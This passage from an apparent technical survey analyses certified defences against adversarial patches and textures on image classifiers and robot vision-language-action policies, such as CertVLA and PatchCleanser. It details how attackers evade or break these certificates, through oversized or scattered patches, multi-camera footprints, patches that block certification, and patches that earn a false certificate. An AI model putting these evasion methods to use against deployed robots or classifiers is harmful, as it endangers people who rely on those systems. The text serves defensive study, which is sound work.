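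Chen and colleagues tested four policies on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tasks such as picking up and placing objects, with 50 trials per task. The table gives the average share of failed trials.

| Policy | Original object | Random noise texture | Optimised texture | Optimised for chosen actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
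| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% | 71.2% |

Random noise on the same surface did little harm, so most of the damage comes from the optimised pattern. JPEG compression, blurring and other simple ways of cleaning up the image barely helped.

A flat patch caused more failures than the texture under ideal conditions, with a failure rate of 100%, but its rate fell to 67.4% when the camera angle changed and 63.4% when the object rotated. The texture's failure rate stayed above 80% in both cases. On a real robot arm with 3D-printed objects, the texture caused failure in about 67% of trials at various object positions, and the flat patch in 41% to 51%.

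### The test for inclusion

The attacked image has the same formula that defines bounded support, with the object's outline as the region, but the formula doesn't limit the region's size. A texture attack belongs to the bounded-support threat model if, in every image the policy receives from a protected camera, all visible changed pixels fit inside one allowed region, usually a square of side P.

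As with patches, it doesn't matter how the attacker made the texture or how strong its colours are. Chen and colleagues also tried faint textures, which change each colour value by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, but even these fail the test if the object looks too large in the image. A garish texture on a small object passes, as would a pattern of projected light if all the pixels it changes fit inside the square.

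The allowed square has to cover only the pixels where the texture is visible. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), which attacks with a square patch 25 cm wide, uses scene depth in its simulation to work out which parts of the patch each camera can see. A gripper in front of a textured object may shrink the changed region, but if it hides only the middle, the square still has to enclose the visible parts on both sides.

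The test also depends on which images the policy uses. *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) repaints a single bowl or plate and uses the same texture in ten tasks, which lowers the mean success rate from 90.0% to 48.4% across two policies and two groups of tasks. Of these policies, OpenVLA uses only the camera that overlooks the workspace, while π0.5 also uses the wrist camera, so the same bowl could pass the test for OpenVLA and fail it for π0.5. In these experiments, π0.5 carries out five actions before it takes new images, so it doesn't matter if the footprint is too large only between those images.

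A second camera also complicates the defence. The object appears at a different place in each image, so the defender needs a pair of masks, one per image, that hides it in both. With 64 possible masks per image, the first round alone has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs.

### A six-centimetre object

A pinhole camera model gives the size of the footprint. If an object of width S faces the camera at distance Z, it spans

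w = f × S / Z

pixels, where f is the focal length measured in pixels. For an image 224 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view,

f = 112 / tan 30° ≈ 194.

Suppose an object is 6 cm wide and the certificate is for P = 38. From a camera 0.8 m away, the object spans 194 × 0.06 / 0.8 ≈ 15 pixels, well within the 38-pixel limit. From the wrist camera at 0.15 m, it spans about 78 pixels, more than twice the limit. The certificate therefore covers the first image but not the second, even though the texture is the same.

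Near the limit, the defender also has to allow for pixels that the object only partly covers. An object that spans 37.5 pixels can touch 39 of them, so the calculated width should be at most 37. This means the object must be at least about 5.25 times its own width away from this camera. The 6 cm object fails the test once the camera comes within about 31 cm, which a wrist camera may well do when the robot reaches for it. A wider lens doesn't solve the problem, because even with a 90-degree field of view the object spans 45 pixels at 0.15 m.

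By the same rule, the 25 cm patch has to be about 1.3 m away. At 0.8 m, it spans 61 pixels if it faces the camera. If it lies flat on a table, it looks shorter from front to back, but it is still more than 38 pixels wide.

Higher resolution alone makes no difference, because doubling the number of pixels per side also doubles the object's width in pixels. The 38-pixel limit is 17% of the image width, and the object has to stay below that share.

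### Missing measurements

In *CertVLA*, Lu and colleagues tested their defence against textures made with *Tex3D* and state that the visible change must satisfy the bounded-support threat model. Their main text reports no measured footprints to confirm that it did. The main text of Chen and colleagues' paper also doesn't give the size of the textured objects in pixels. Unless the supplement to *CertVLA* contains such measurements, its certified success rates against textures depend on an unchecked assumption that the visible changes stayed within the threat model's bound.

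The defence cannot check whether the texture stays within the assumed size bound, because it never measures the changed region. If the texture was too large in one of the images, the run may still count as certified even though the theorem does not apply to that run.

The measurement would be easy in simulation because Chen and colleagues' method already computes the object's outline in every frame. A researcher would only have to draw the smallest upright rectangle around the visible part and check that its longer side never exceeds P in any image the policy receives. On a real robot, the researcher would have to trace the object in the recorded images or calculate a bound from the object's size and its smallest distance from each camera.

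### Hiding the object the robot needs

A texture that passes the test can still be hard to defend against. A mask can hide a patch on an empty part of the table and leave everything the robot needs in view, but when a texture covers the object the robot has to pick up, any mask that hides the texture also hides the object.

The mask also hides some of the surroundings. With the 64-mask set for P = 38, each mask is 61 pixels wide, or about 25 cm at a distance of 0.8 m. The policy would have to infer where a 6 cm object is from the instruction, the position of its own arm and what is visible outside the mask.

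In Lu and colleagues' defence, the robot acts on an image with one mask, which may not hide the object. But a certificate requires the action to stay similar under every second mask, including the one that hides the object, so a policy that relies on seeing the object will tend to fail the check. Lu and colleagues allow larger differences in action for pairs of masks that change the action more in normal runs. This makes certificates easier to obtain when a mask hides something important, but the certified action may then be further from the attack-free one.

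In the paper's experiments, larger masks lowered both the share of successful runs and the share certified, even with the number of masks fixed at 64. The decline was larger for OpenVLA-OFT than for π0. The paper attributes the decline to the loss of visual information that the task requires. It also reports that policies keep working under randomly placed masks, but this is weaker evidence for textures because a random mask usually leaves a small object visible.

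Raising P to cover close-up views makes the loss worse. To certify the 78-pixel footprint with 64 masks, the defender needs masks 96 pixels wide. Each mask then hides 18% of the image instead of 7%, and two together can hide more than a third.

### Several objects, clothing and vehicles

Two painted objects can fail the test together even if each passes on its own. At 0.8 m, a 6 cm object spans 15 pixels, and a single 38-pixel square has to enclose both objects. Their outer edges can therefore be at most about 15 cm apart, which leaves a gap of roughly 3 cm between them. If the robot moves them further apart, the certificate no longer applies.

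The same problem can arise with clothing on a single person. In *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) put patterns on three, seven or eight separate areas of a person's clothes and accessories, including a face mask. The allowed square has to reach from the highest pattern to the lowest. If the patterns span a 1.7 m tall person from head to foot, the example camera has to be about 9 m away for the square to contain them.

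Vehicles are larger still. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) cover the outer surface of a simulated Audi E-Tron with an optimised texture and photograph it from all sides and several heights. The texture reduced the average precision of YOLOv3, the detector used to design it, from 90.17% to 2.16%, and that of five other detectors to between 6% and 28%.

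The texture left the tyres uncovered, and they still helped the detector. Average precision was 12.53% with the camera level with the car, where the tyres are easy to see, but zero from most of the higher angles. Leaving the tyres uncovered does not help with the inclusion test, because the square must enclose all the painted parts around them.

Liang and colleagues tested distances from 5 to 15 m, and average precision stayed below 4% at each of them. Seen from the side, a car about 4.9 m long must be roughly 26 m from the example camera to fit within 38 pixels, so it would exceed that limit at every distance they tested. From the front, where the car is about 1.9 m wide, 10 m is enough. Their physical experiment used printed 1:24 scale models, but a scale model's footprint in the image is no smaller if the camera moves closer in proportion. A 20 cm model at 62 cm looks as large as the full-sized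 car at 15 m.

At 5 m, the side of the car spans about 190 of the 224 pixels. A defender could choose P = 190, but the mask that removes the texture would also remove the car, and a correct detector would report no car in the masked image.

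## What can be proved for a robot that is attacked over many steps?

The certificates for image classifiers compare labels, but a robot policy returns numbers, such as how far to move the gripper in each direction. Covering part of the image changes these numbers slightly even without an attack, so masked predictions almost never agree exactly. Each action also changes what the cameras see next, so one wrong movement can take the arm somewhere it would not otherwise have gone.

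If a proof guaranteed that an attack could not change the robot's action at any step, the whole run would stay the same too. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this approach is fragile, because a single step without a guarantee leaves the whole run without one. In the video game Pong, their example, the paddle's movements matter a lot when the ball is close and hardly at all when it is flying away. A proof that requires every movement to stay the same can fail because of a movement that doesn't affect the score.

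### Certifying the reward

Kumar and colleagues therefore certify the total reward of a run and let individual actions change. Their defence adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy uses it. The attacker may alter every observation too, and may choose each change after seeing what the agent has done so far, but has one budget B for the whole run:

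√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B,

where ‖ε_t‖ is the L2 size of the change at step t. The attacker can spread this budget evenly or save it for the moments when the ball is near the paddle.

Earlier proofs based on Gaussian noise, which covered single images, assume that an attack shifts the distribution of noisy images by a fixed amount without changing its shape. This assumption fails when the attacker reacts to the agent's actions. The agent's first action reveals partial information about the noise in its first observation, and the attacker can use this to choose how to change the second observation, so the shift at step two depends on the noise at step one.

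The paper's main result is that reacting does not make the worst case any worse. The lowest guarantee comes from an attacker who spends the whole budget on one number in the first observation. If an unattacked run reaches a given reward with probability at least p, an attacked run reaches it with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.9, the guarantee is 61% for B = σ and 24% for B = 2σ.

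In one round of Pong, which takes about 100 steps, the guaranteed reward was higher than what an undefended agent got under attack. For a full game, played until one side has 21 goals, the guarantee was too weak to be useful. The formula allows for an early change to affect every later reward, but the rounds of Pong are almost independent. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps the noisy policy and uses optimisation to find the lower bound on the average total reward directly.

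An L2 budget is badly suited to patches. The Pong agent receives greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels. A 14-pixel square covers 2.8% of a frame, about the same share as the 38-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image. Turning the square from black to white changes the frame by an L2 distance of 14, and keeping it white for 100 frames uses a budget of √100 × 14 = 140. To keep B/σ at 1, the defender would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 140 to pixel values between 0 and 1, which would hide the game from the agent.

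### How CertVLA compares actions

CertVLA, the robot defence by Lu and colleagues, uses masks, so it doesn't matter how strongly the patch changes the pixels. But it certifies actions, which is weaker than guaranteeing a reward.

Each time the robot queries its policy π, the policy receives two camera images, the arm's own position readings and the instruction. It returns a chunk of future actions, each with D coordinates. The robot carries out the first h actions and then queries the policy again. Given a covering mask set M₁, …, M_K, the defence computes two kinds of prediction for an input x:

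A_i = π(M_i(x)), with one mask,

A_{i,j} = π(M_j(M_i(x))), with a second mask added.

A_i is called the anchor. If no second mask changes the action by more than a set tolerance, the anchor passes and the robot carries out A_i. The second masks are used only for this check, so the robot chooses its action from an image with one square missing.

Comparing with an anchor instead of the unmasked prediction lets attacked images pass, because the patch does not affect an anchor whose mask hides it.

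The distance between a two-mask prediction A and an anchor B is an average over the h executed actions and the D coordinates:

d(A, B) = (1/hD) × Σ |A_{r,u} − B_{r,u}| / η_u(B_{r,u}).

Here r indexes the actions, u indexes the coordinates, and η_u(b) is the distance from b to the farther end of the coordinate's valid range. Suppose a coordinate runs from −1 to 1, the anchor value is 0.5 and the second mask changes it to 0.2. The farther end, −1, is 1.5 from the anchor, so this coordinate contributes 0.3/1.5 = 0.2 before averaging. The order matters, because swapping the two values would give 0.3/1.2 = 0.25.

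Averaging can hide a serious error. With eight actions of seven coordinates each, the distance is an average over 56 numbers. If the only difference is that the gripper opens fully during one action, the distance is 1/56, or about 0.018. Slight differences in every coordinate can produce the same distance without making the robot drop the object, as the open gripper does.

To set a separate tolerance for each ordered pair of masks, Lu and colleagues record its distances on unattacked runs and take the 95th percentile, Q_{i,j}. The normalised score is

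z_{i,j} = d(A_{i,j}, A_i) / (Q_{i,j} + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An anchor passes if all its scores are at most τ, a threshold shared by all pairs. Suppose there are three masks, and one query on an unattacked run gives these scores:

| Anchor | Second mask 1 | Second mask 2 | Second mask 3 | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
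| Mask 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Mask 3 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 2.1 |

One passing anchor is enough, so this query needs a threshold of at least 0.9. Every query in the run has to pass, so if the hardest one needs 1.2, that is the score of the whole episode. In general,

S = max over queries, min over anchors, max over second masks, of z.

### Setting the threshold

The defence chooses τ by conformal prediction, a method that turns scores from past cases into a limit for new ones. It runs n further unattacked episodes, sorts their scores, and sets τ to the k-th smallest, with

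k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

α sets how many unattacked episodes may fail the check. With nine episodes, α = 0.5 gives k = 5, so τ is the median score, and α = 0.1 gives k = 9, so τ is the largest score.

The guarantee requires the old and new episodes to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*). The new episode's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it is among the k lowest with probability at least k/(n + 1). Since k/(n + 1) is at least 1 − α, a new unattacked episode passes with probability at least 1 − α.

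Lu and colleagues use α = 0.5 in their main experiments, so the method guarantees only that half of all unattacked episodes will pass. Lowering α would let more of them pass, but it would raise τ and allow the certified actions to differ more from the clean ones. For comparison, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses α = 0.1 in its standard example.

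The probability of 1 − α is also an average over possible calibration sets. According to *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), the true pass rate for a particular set typically differs from 1 − α by around √(α(1 − α)/n). For α = 0.5 and n = 50 calibration episodes, the difference is about seven percentage points.

The defence itself can also break exchangeability. A defended robot acts on masked images and may follow a different path from an undefended one. If the undefended policy controlled the robot during calibration, the scores come from a different kind of run, and the guarantee for unattacked episodes doesn't strictly apply when the defence is running. The certificate against patches does not depend on correct calibration, because its proof holds for any τ.

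### Why a passing anchor is close to a clean prediction

The proof starts with an erasure lemma. Let x′ be an attacked version of x that differs from it only inside an allowed region R. Some mask M_h covers R completely. Then, for every mask M_i,

M_h(M_i(x′)) = M_h(M_i(x)).

The reason is the same as for PatchCleanser: x′ and x differ only inside R, and M_h overwrites every pixel there with fixed values.

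Now suppose the defence receives x′ and certifies the anchor A′_i, the prediction for x′ under mask i. This anchor has passed the check against every second mask, including M_h. The defender doesn't know which mask is M_h, but doesn't need to. By the lemma, the policy receives the same input in that check as it would without the attack, so its prediction is the clean one, A_{i,h}. Therefore,

d(A_{i,h}, A′_i) ≤ τ(Q_{i,h} + ε).

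By Theorem 1 of the paper, the action the robot carries out is within the tolerance of a prediction that the patch could not influence. The anchor may still have the patch in view, since M_i doesn't have to be the mask that covers the patch.

π0 and π0.5 start each prediction from random noise, so the same image can lead to different actions. The argument still works, because the prediction the defence computed under M_h is one the policy could also have made without the patch.

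### From one query to a whole run

The defence certifies a run if every query in it passes. By Theorem 2, each chunk executed in a certified run is within the tolerance of a clean prediction, even if the patch moves between queries. The proof applies Theorem 1 to each query. An attacker can choose the next patch after watching the robot, but the next image still differs from a clean one only inside an allowed region. Because the masks are fixed, there is also no hidden noise for the attacker to learn about from the robot's movements, which was the difficulty for Kumar and colleagues.

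The clean image in this theorem is the one the cameras would have taken at the same moment without the patch, with the arm and the objects where they are now, so the theorem does not compare the robot with one that was never attacked. Suppose the tolerance allows the attacker to push the gripper 1 mm to the left in every chunk. After 30 chunks, the gripper could be 3 cm off course even though every query was certified. The policy may well correct the drift, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

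To guarantee that the task succeeds, Lu and colleagues add a condition called dual-mask rollout correctness. It requires every defended run to succeed if each of its chunks stays within the tolerance of some clean two-mask prediction. Under this condition, a certified run succeeds by definition.

A defender can check PatchCleanser's similar condition on any labelled image. But the robot condition covers every path along which an attacker could steer the arm within the tolerances, and nobody can list them all. The paper's tests with random masks make the robot condition more plausible but don't establish it. Counting the certified runs that failed would test it more directly, but the results table doesn't show this number because it counts a run as certified only if it also succeeded.

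### The cost of a query

The defence first runs the policy on the unmasked image. With 64 masks, it may then have to compute 64 anchors and 64 second-mask predictions for each, so the worst case is

1 + 64 × (1 + 64) = 4,161 model calls.

If all masks fill their squares with the same value, applying two masks in either order gives the same image, so storing the results reduces the total to 2,081 calls. The procedure also rejects an anchor at its first failed check and stops at the first anchor that passes. Even in the best case, a certificate takes 66 calls.

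Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, run OpenVLA-OFT at 20 actions per second in chunks of eight, which leaves 0.4 seconds between queries. At that pace, the defence would need 165 calls per second in the best case and more than 10,000 in the worst. A robot that can wait between chunks could run the defence more slowly, but one that has to catch a moving object could not.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

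Lu and colleagues tested four policies on the four task suites of LIBERO, the simulated benchmark, with patches and with textures from *Tex3D*. They had fine-tuned OpenVLA on images with two masks. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of runs that succeeded with the defence, and the second is the percentage that also passed the check at every query.

| Attack and policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
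|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, OpenVLA | 96 / 96 | 96 / 64 | 96 / 94 | 88 / 76 | 94.0 / 82.5 |
| Patch, OpenVLA-OFT | 98 / 98 | 94 / 94 | 98 / 98 | 86 / 86 | 94.0 / 94.0 |
| Patch, π0 | 82 / 36 | 92 / 84 | 86 / 61 | 74 / 66 | 83.5 / 61.8 |
| Patch, π0.5 | 96 / 72 | 97 / 89 | 84 / 68 | 86 / 77 | 90.8 / 76.5 |
| Texture, OpenVLA | 84 / 82 | 77 / 30 | 83 / 83 | 37 / 30 | 70.3 / 56.3 |
| Texture, OpenVLA-OFT | 88 / 88 | 94 / 92 | 90 / 90 | 40 / 37 | 78.0 / 76.8 |
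| Texture, π0 | 88 / 38 | 92 / 80 | 82 / 62 | 74 / 70 | 84.0 / 62.5 |
| Texture, π0.5 | 100 / 92 | 94 / 88 | 94 / 88 | 90 / 86 | 94.5 / 88.5 |

Most of the success rates under attack are high. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, the same kind of texture made undefended policies fail in 69% to 88% of trials. Results are weaker on the Long suite, whose tasks have several stages. With textured objects, the two OpenVLA policies completed only 37% and 40% of these tasks. On the Spatial suite, π0 completed most tasks, but fewer than half of its successes had a certificate.

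The certified rates are surprisingly high for α = 0.5. Angelopoulos and Bates also put an upper limit on the chance of passing under conformal prediction. If no scores are tied, it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or 52% with 50 calibration episodes. Yet at least 94% of OpenVLA-OFT's runs passed under the patch attack, even though an attack should make the masked predictions less likely to agree. The test runs were probably not exchangeable with the calibration runs, or many scores were tied. Theorem 1 holds either way, but α = 0.5 is then a poor guide to how strict the check was in these tests.

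The physical test used π0.5 on one arm of a two-armed robot, with one camera overlooking the scene and one on the wrist. In ten trials of a pick-and-place task, the arm succeeded nine times without a patch and four times with one. With the defence, it succeeded six times, and three of those successes were certified. The gain of two successes is weak evidence that the defence helps. If every trial had an even chance of success with or without the defence, the defended arm would still have at least two more successes than the undefended arm about a quarter of the time.

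### Can an attacker prevent certification?

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is a lower bound that comes from checking clean test images. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) calls this offline certification and distinguishes it from online certification, which checks each input as the system receives it. CertVLA works online, and its 94% is the share of runs that succeeded and passed under the patches Lu and colleagues tried. A different patch could lower that share.

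The erasure lemma shows where an attacker could make the check fail. If an anchor's mask covers the patch, every score in its row is the same as on the clean image, whatever the patch looks like. If that row passes without an attack, the query passes under every patch in that place. But calibration requires only that at least one row passes, and that row's mask may cover an empty corner of the table.

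In the three-mask example, let τ be 1.2, so only the second row passes. An attacker places a patch that mask 1 covers and masks 2 and 3 leave visible. The first row fails, as it does on the clean image. To make the other two rows fail, the patch must move their anchors far enough from the predictions in which mask 1 hides it. Any patch that strongly changes the robot's actions under masks 2 and 3 does this and leaves the query uncertified.

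A defender could rule this out for a given clean image by checking that every allowed patch position lies under at least one mask whose row passes. This check would certify the image offline, but only for that one state of the scene. During an attack, the robot may reach states that the defender never tested, so unattacked runs cannot give a lower bound for whole episodes.

The patches in the experiments were not designed to defeat the check. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), which supplied one of the patch attacks, optimises a single patch to work at random positions and across time steps and viewpoints. The attack in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* also keeps its patch fixed once it begins. Theorem 2 still holds if the attacker changes the patch at every query, for example on a screen, but the published success rates don't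 show how often the robot would receive a certificate against such an attacker.

When no anchor passes, CertVLA returns the anchor with the lowest score so far, marks it as uncertified, and lets the robot carry it out. The attacker may have influenced this action. A more cautious controller would stop the robot, but then anyone could stop it with a suitable sticker. Lorenz and colleagues show that such a fallback can be an attractive target. By poisoning 1% of a classifier's training data, they reduced the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points. Their attack requires access to the training process, whereas a patch that blocks CertVLA's check only needs to be in view of the camera.

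### When both cameras see the patch

The wrist camera and the overhead camera usually show the same sticker in different places. Lu and colleagues require the sticker's footprint to be small enough in each image, but they define the covering property for a single region and don't explain how one mask applies to two images.

The erasure lemma fails if no single mask hides the patch in both cameras' images. This happens, for example, when each mask blanks the same square in both images but the patch appears at the top left of one and the bottom right of the other. It also happens when the masks apply to only one camera, because the other camera's image still contains the patch.

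The defender could fix this by choosing the two squares independently. With 64 positions in each image, the 4,096 joint masks require up to 1 + 4,096 × 4,097 = 16,781,313 model calls per query. With four positions per image, there are 16 joint masks and at most 273 calls, but for P = 38 each square hides about a third of its image. Alternatively, the defender could blank the whole wrist image in every mask and use the usual 64 positions for the overhead camera. That keeps the worst case at 4,161 calls and makes the lemma true, provided the policy can still perform its task without the wrist view.

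The theorem does not apply to runs in which the patch was visible to both cameras, even if every query passed the check, unless the masks in the experiments covered both footprints.

### Damage that outlasts the patch

A certificate compares the robot's action with what the policy would do from the robot's current position, so it matters how well the policy does from positions an attack has pushed the robot into. Wu and colleagues measured this by running OpenVLA-OFT in simulation with a patch in view of both cameras, then removing the patch and letting the same policy continue with clean images. The patch was 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the image. They inserted it digitally, so perspective and printing had no effect.

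They removed the patch either when it first had a sustained effect on the actions or one, two or five chunks later. Five chunks last two seconds. For comparison, they ran the same episodes with three other disturbances: a patch of random pixels, which blocks the view just as much; action errors as large as those caused by the attack but in random directions; and action errors of the same size that always pointed the same way. Every run had the same number of steps left to finish the task.

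| Disturbance, removed after five chunks | Long tasks completed | Goal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random patch | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| Errors in random directions | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Errors in one fixed direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Optimised patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |

Runs with a blocked view, or with errors of the same size or steadiness, mostly recovered, so these disturbances do not explain the result. The optimised patch pushed the robot into positions that were much harder to recover from, and Wu and colleagues have not identified why. The damage was physically reversible, since no object left the workspace and every failed run ended because it ran out of steps.

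How long the patch stayed made a large difference. On the Long tasks, 77.9% of runs recovered if the patch disappeared as soon as its effect began, and 70.7% if it stayed for one more chunk. The experiment tested only one attack method, in simulation. In a smaller test, the original OpenVLA recovered in 3.0% of runs five chunks after an optimised patch took effect, compared with 42.4% after a random one.

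A partly certified run offers little assurance. If the check fails for five chunks and then passes for the rest, the later actions agree with the policy's clean predictions, but those predictions may no longer complete the task. In a fully certified run, the tolerance limits the attacker's influence on every chunk, though small deviations can still add up.

Wu and colleagues also trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to act correctly while the patch is still visible. They tested it on runs that the original policy could have finished if the patch had been removed. On the Long tasks, the original policy completed 7.7% of these runs with the patch in view. The adapter raised this to 47.4% when they switched it on one chunk after the attack took effect, but to only 20.5% when they waited five chunks. Ordinary training on patched images did about as well, so the timing mattered more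 than the method.

CertVLA produces its warning before the robot carries out the chunk it applies to, so a controller that stopped at the first failed check would keep the arm from acting on that prediction. The published procedure instead carries out the uncertified action and continues.

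## What happens when the altered area is larger, scattered or spreads beyond its edge?

The certificates described so far cover only attacks whose support fits inside one allowed region. An attacker can easily exceed that limit by printing a larger sticker, or by cutting one up and spreading out the pieces. Image processing can also exceed it by spreading a change over neighbouring pixels. The attacked image then lies outside A(x), so the guarantee no longer applies. The attack may still fail, because the network and the masks are unchanged.

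### Oversized squares and scattered pieces

*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested both single-patch and scattered attacks against PatchCleanser. The tests used 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset and let the attacker change 3%, 6% or 12% of the pixels. LaVAN puts all of these pixels in one square. RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues, 2018), which can make a classifier misread a stop sign, uses several separate stickers. The paper's new attack, also called DorPatch, spreads its changes over the whole image in squares of at least 7 × 7 pixels, so a 3% limit on a 224 × 224 image allows up to about 30 squares.

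The table gives the ImageNet results with PatchCleanser set up for one square patch of 3%. The last column is the share of attacked images that received a wrong label and a certificate for it.

| Attack | Pixels changed | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, PatchCleanser | Wrong label certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN | 3% | 6.2% | 89.1% | 0% |
| LaVAN | 6% | 1.2% | 82.8% | 0% |
| LaVAN | 12% | 0% | 76.2% | 0% |
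| RP2 | 3% | 0% | 56.4% | 0.8% |
| RP2 | 6% | 0% | 25.8% | 2.7% |
| RP2 | 12% | 0% | 16.7% | 5.5% |
| DorPatch | 3% | 4.4% | 10.2% | 49.8% |
| DorPatch | 6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 80.9% |
| DorPatch | 12% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 87.1% |

A square with 12% of the pixels is about 78 pixels wide. PatchCleanser's 36 default masks are each about 69 pixels wide at this setting, so none can cover the whole square. The defence still returned the right label for 76.2% of the images, and masks sized for the 12% square raised this to only 81.6%. Exceeding the limit gained this attacker little because a patch often stops working when a mask hides most of it. However, LaVAN isn't designed to work when partly hidden, and an oversized square designed to do so might do far more damage.

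RP2 was more harmful than the paper by He and colleagues suggests. It cut accuracy to 16.7% in their results, although they write that it cannot evade PatchCleanser. However, it rarely produced a certificate for the wrong label.

DorPatch caused both wrong labels and false certificates. When PatchCleanser was set up for a 12% square, each mask was about 102 pixels wide and covered a fifth of the image. Its accuracy against the 12% attack was still 1.0%, and it wrongly certified 75.8% of images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, no image kept its correct label when the attack changed 12% of the pixels and the defence was set for 3%. About nine in ten images received a false certificate.

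This success also depends on DorPatch's patches still working when a mask hides part of them. When He and colleagues removed that property but kept the scattering, PatchCleanser classified at least 86.7% of the images correctly under a 3% attack and certified no wrong labels.

### How a wrong label gets a certificate

Without the true label, PatchCleanser's check can establish only that the two-mask predictions agree, and a patch that survives every pair of masks makes them agree on the wrong label. The theorem then yields a true but useless conclusion, that no further patch within the size limit would change that label. (Changes to the whole image can produce false certificates in the same way.)

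If an image's two-mask predictions are all correct before the attack, an attack inside the threat model cannot produce a false certificate, because the mask that hides the patch would restore the correct label. A false certificate for such an image is therefore a sign that the attack went outside A(x), but the user cannot tell that the certificate is false.

With a ResNet and the 3% setting, Xiang and colleagues certified 50.0% of clean ImageNet images, about 61% of those the defence classified correctly. Under the 12% DorPatch attack, 87.1% of images received a false certificate, so a user who treated certificates as a sign of safety would have trusted the attacked images more than the clean ones.

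### The test with printed pieces

For the physical test, He and colleagues printed two ImageNet photographs of street signs and stuck them to a wall. They cut out the pieces of a 12% patch and glued them to the prints, where they looked like green stains around the edge of the sign. They filmed the signs with a phone from 0.4 and 0.7 metres, at angles of up to 30 degrees and in different light, and classified 1,000 frames.

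| Attack | No defence | PatchCleanser, 3% | PatchCleanser, 6% | PatchCleanser, 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IAP, one square patch | 16.0% | 91.4% | 90.4% | 66.4% |
| DorPatch | 0% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

IAP is an earlier attack that makes its patch blend into the picture. The results show that a patch split into scattered pieces can still work after being printed, glued and filmed. But the thousand frames come from only two flat, printed photographs, and the table reports accuracy but not the rate of false certificates. Preparing the scattered patch took about 30 minutes, most of it spent cutting, compared with five minutes for the single patch.

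### Did the attack break the proof?

He et al. argue that attackers can, in practice, evade all certified defences that rely on bounded patches. A defender of PatchCleanser can reply that DorPatch doesn't violate its theorem, because the theorem assumes that at least one mask hides all the changed pixels, and DorPatch's images don't meet that condition. The false certificates come from applying the procedure to unlabelled inputs, for which Xiang et al. gave no guarantee.

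The reply is correct, but it justifies the proof, not the choice of threat model. Researchers usually assume bounded support because it resembles what someone with stickers can do, and someone who can attach one sticker can attach thirty. The experiments are good evidence that a single square describes that attacker too narrowly.

The experiments are weaker evidence for the word "all", because PatchCleanser is the only certified defence they include. Voting defences would lose their guarantee too, since pieces spread over the whole image can touch nearly every band or block. To change the result, though, the attacker would have to fool a network whose input is only a narrow strip containing a few of the pieces. That may be harder than fooling a network when a mask covers some of the pieces, and the experiments don't test it.

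In their threat model, He and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to the network but no knowledge of any defence, so keeping the mask size secret would not have helped. Still, they optimised the patches to survive one or two hidden squares, which is how PatchCleanser masks an image. Their attacker has therefore guessed the type of defence without knowing its settings. Keeping the network secret helped more. When they designed 6% patches on one network and tried them on another, 45.3% succeeded.

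### What a wider guarantee costs

A defender can restore the guarantee by enlarging the family of allowed regions. The simplest way is to increase P, which helps against one oversized sticker but not against DorPatch, because the only square that encloses pieces at opposite edges of the image is the image itself.

A larger P lowers PatchCleanser's certified accuracy far more than its clean accuracy. Xiang and colleagues found that clean accuracy on ImageNet stays above 80% even when P is half the image's width, though it drops to 0.1%, the level of random guessing, when P reaches 192 of 224 pixels.

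Larger masks do more harm where a small detail decides the label, as on a traffic sign. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, a 20-pixel patch on a 128-pixel image requires masks 38 pixels wide, which hide 9% of the picture. A sticker twice as wide would require 54-pixel masks, which hide 18%. With ordinary training, accuracy under attack was two to three points lower with PatchCleanser than without it, even against the 20-pixel patch.

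The defender can also allow for more patch shapes or a second patch. Xiang and colleagues tested both on 500 images from each of three datasets, including ImageNette, an easier, ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Allowed attack | Certified, ImageNette | Certified, ImageNet | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square of 1% | 96.6% | 68.2% | 92.6% |
| Any one rectangle of up to 1% | 91.8% | 49.8% | 82.6% |
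| One square of 2% | 95.6% | 63.2% | 91.2% |
| Two squares of 1% each | 89.2% | 45.8% | 76.6% |

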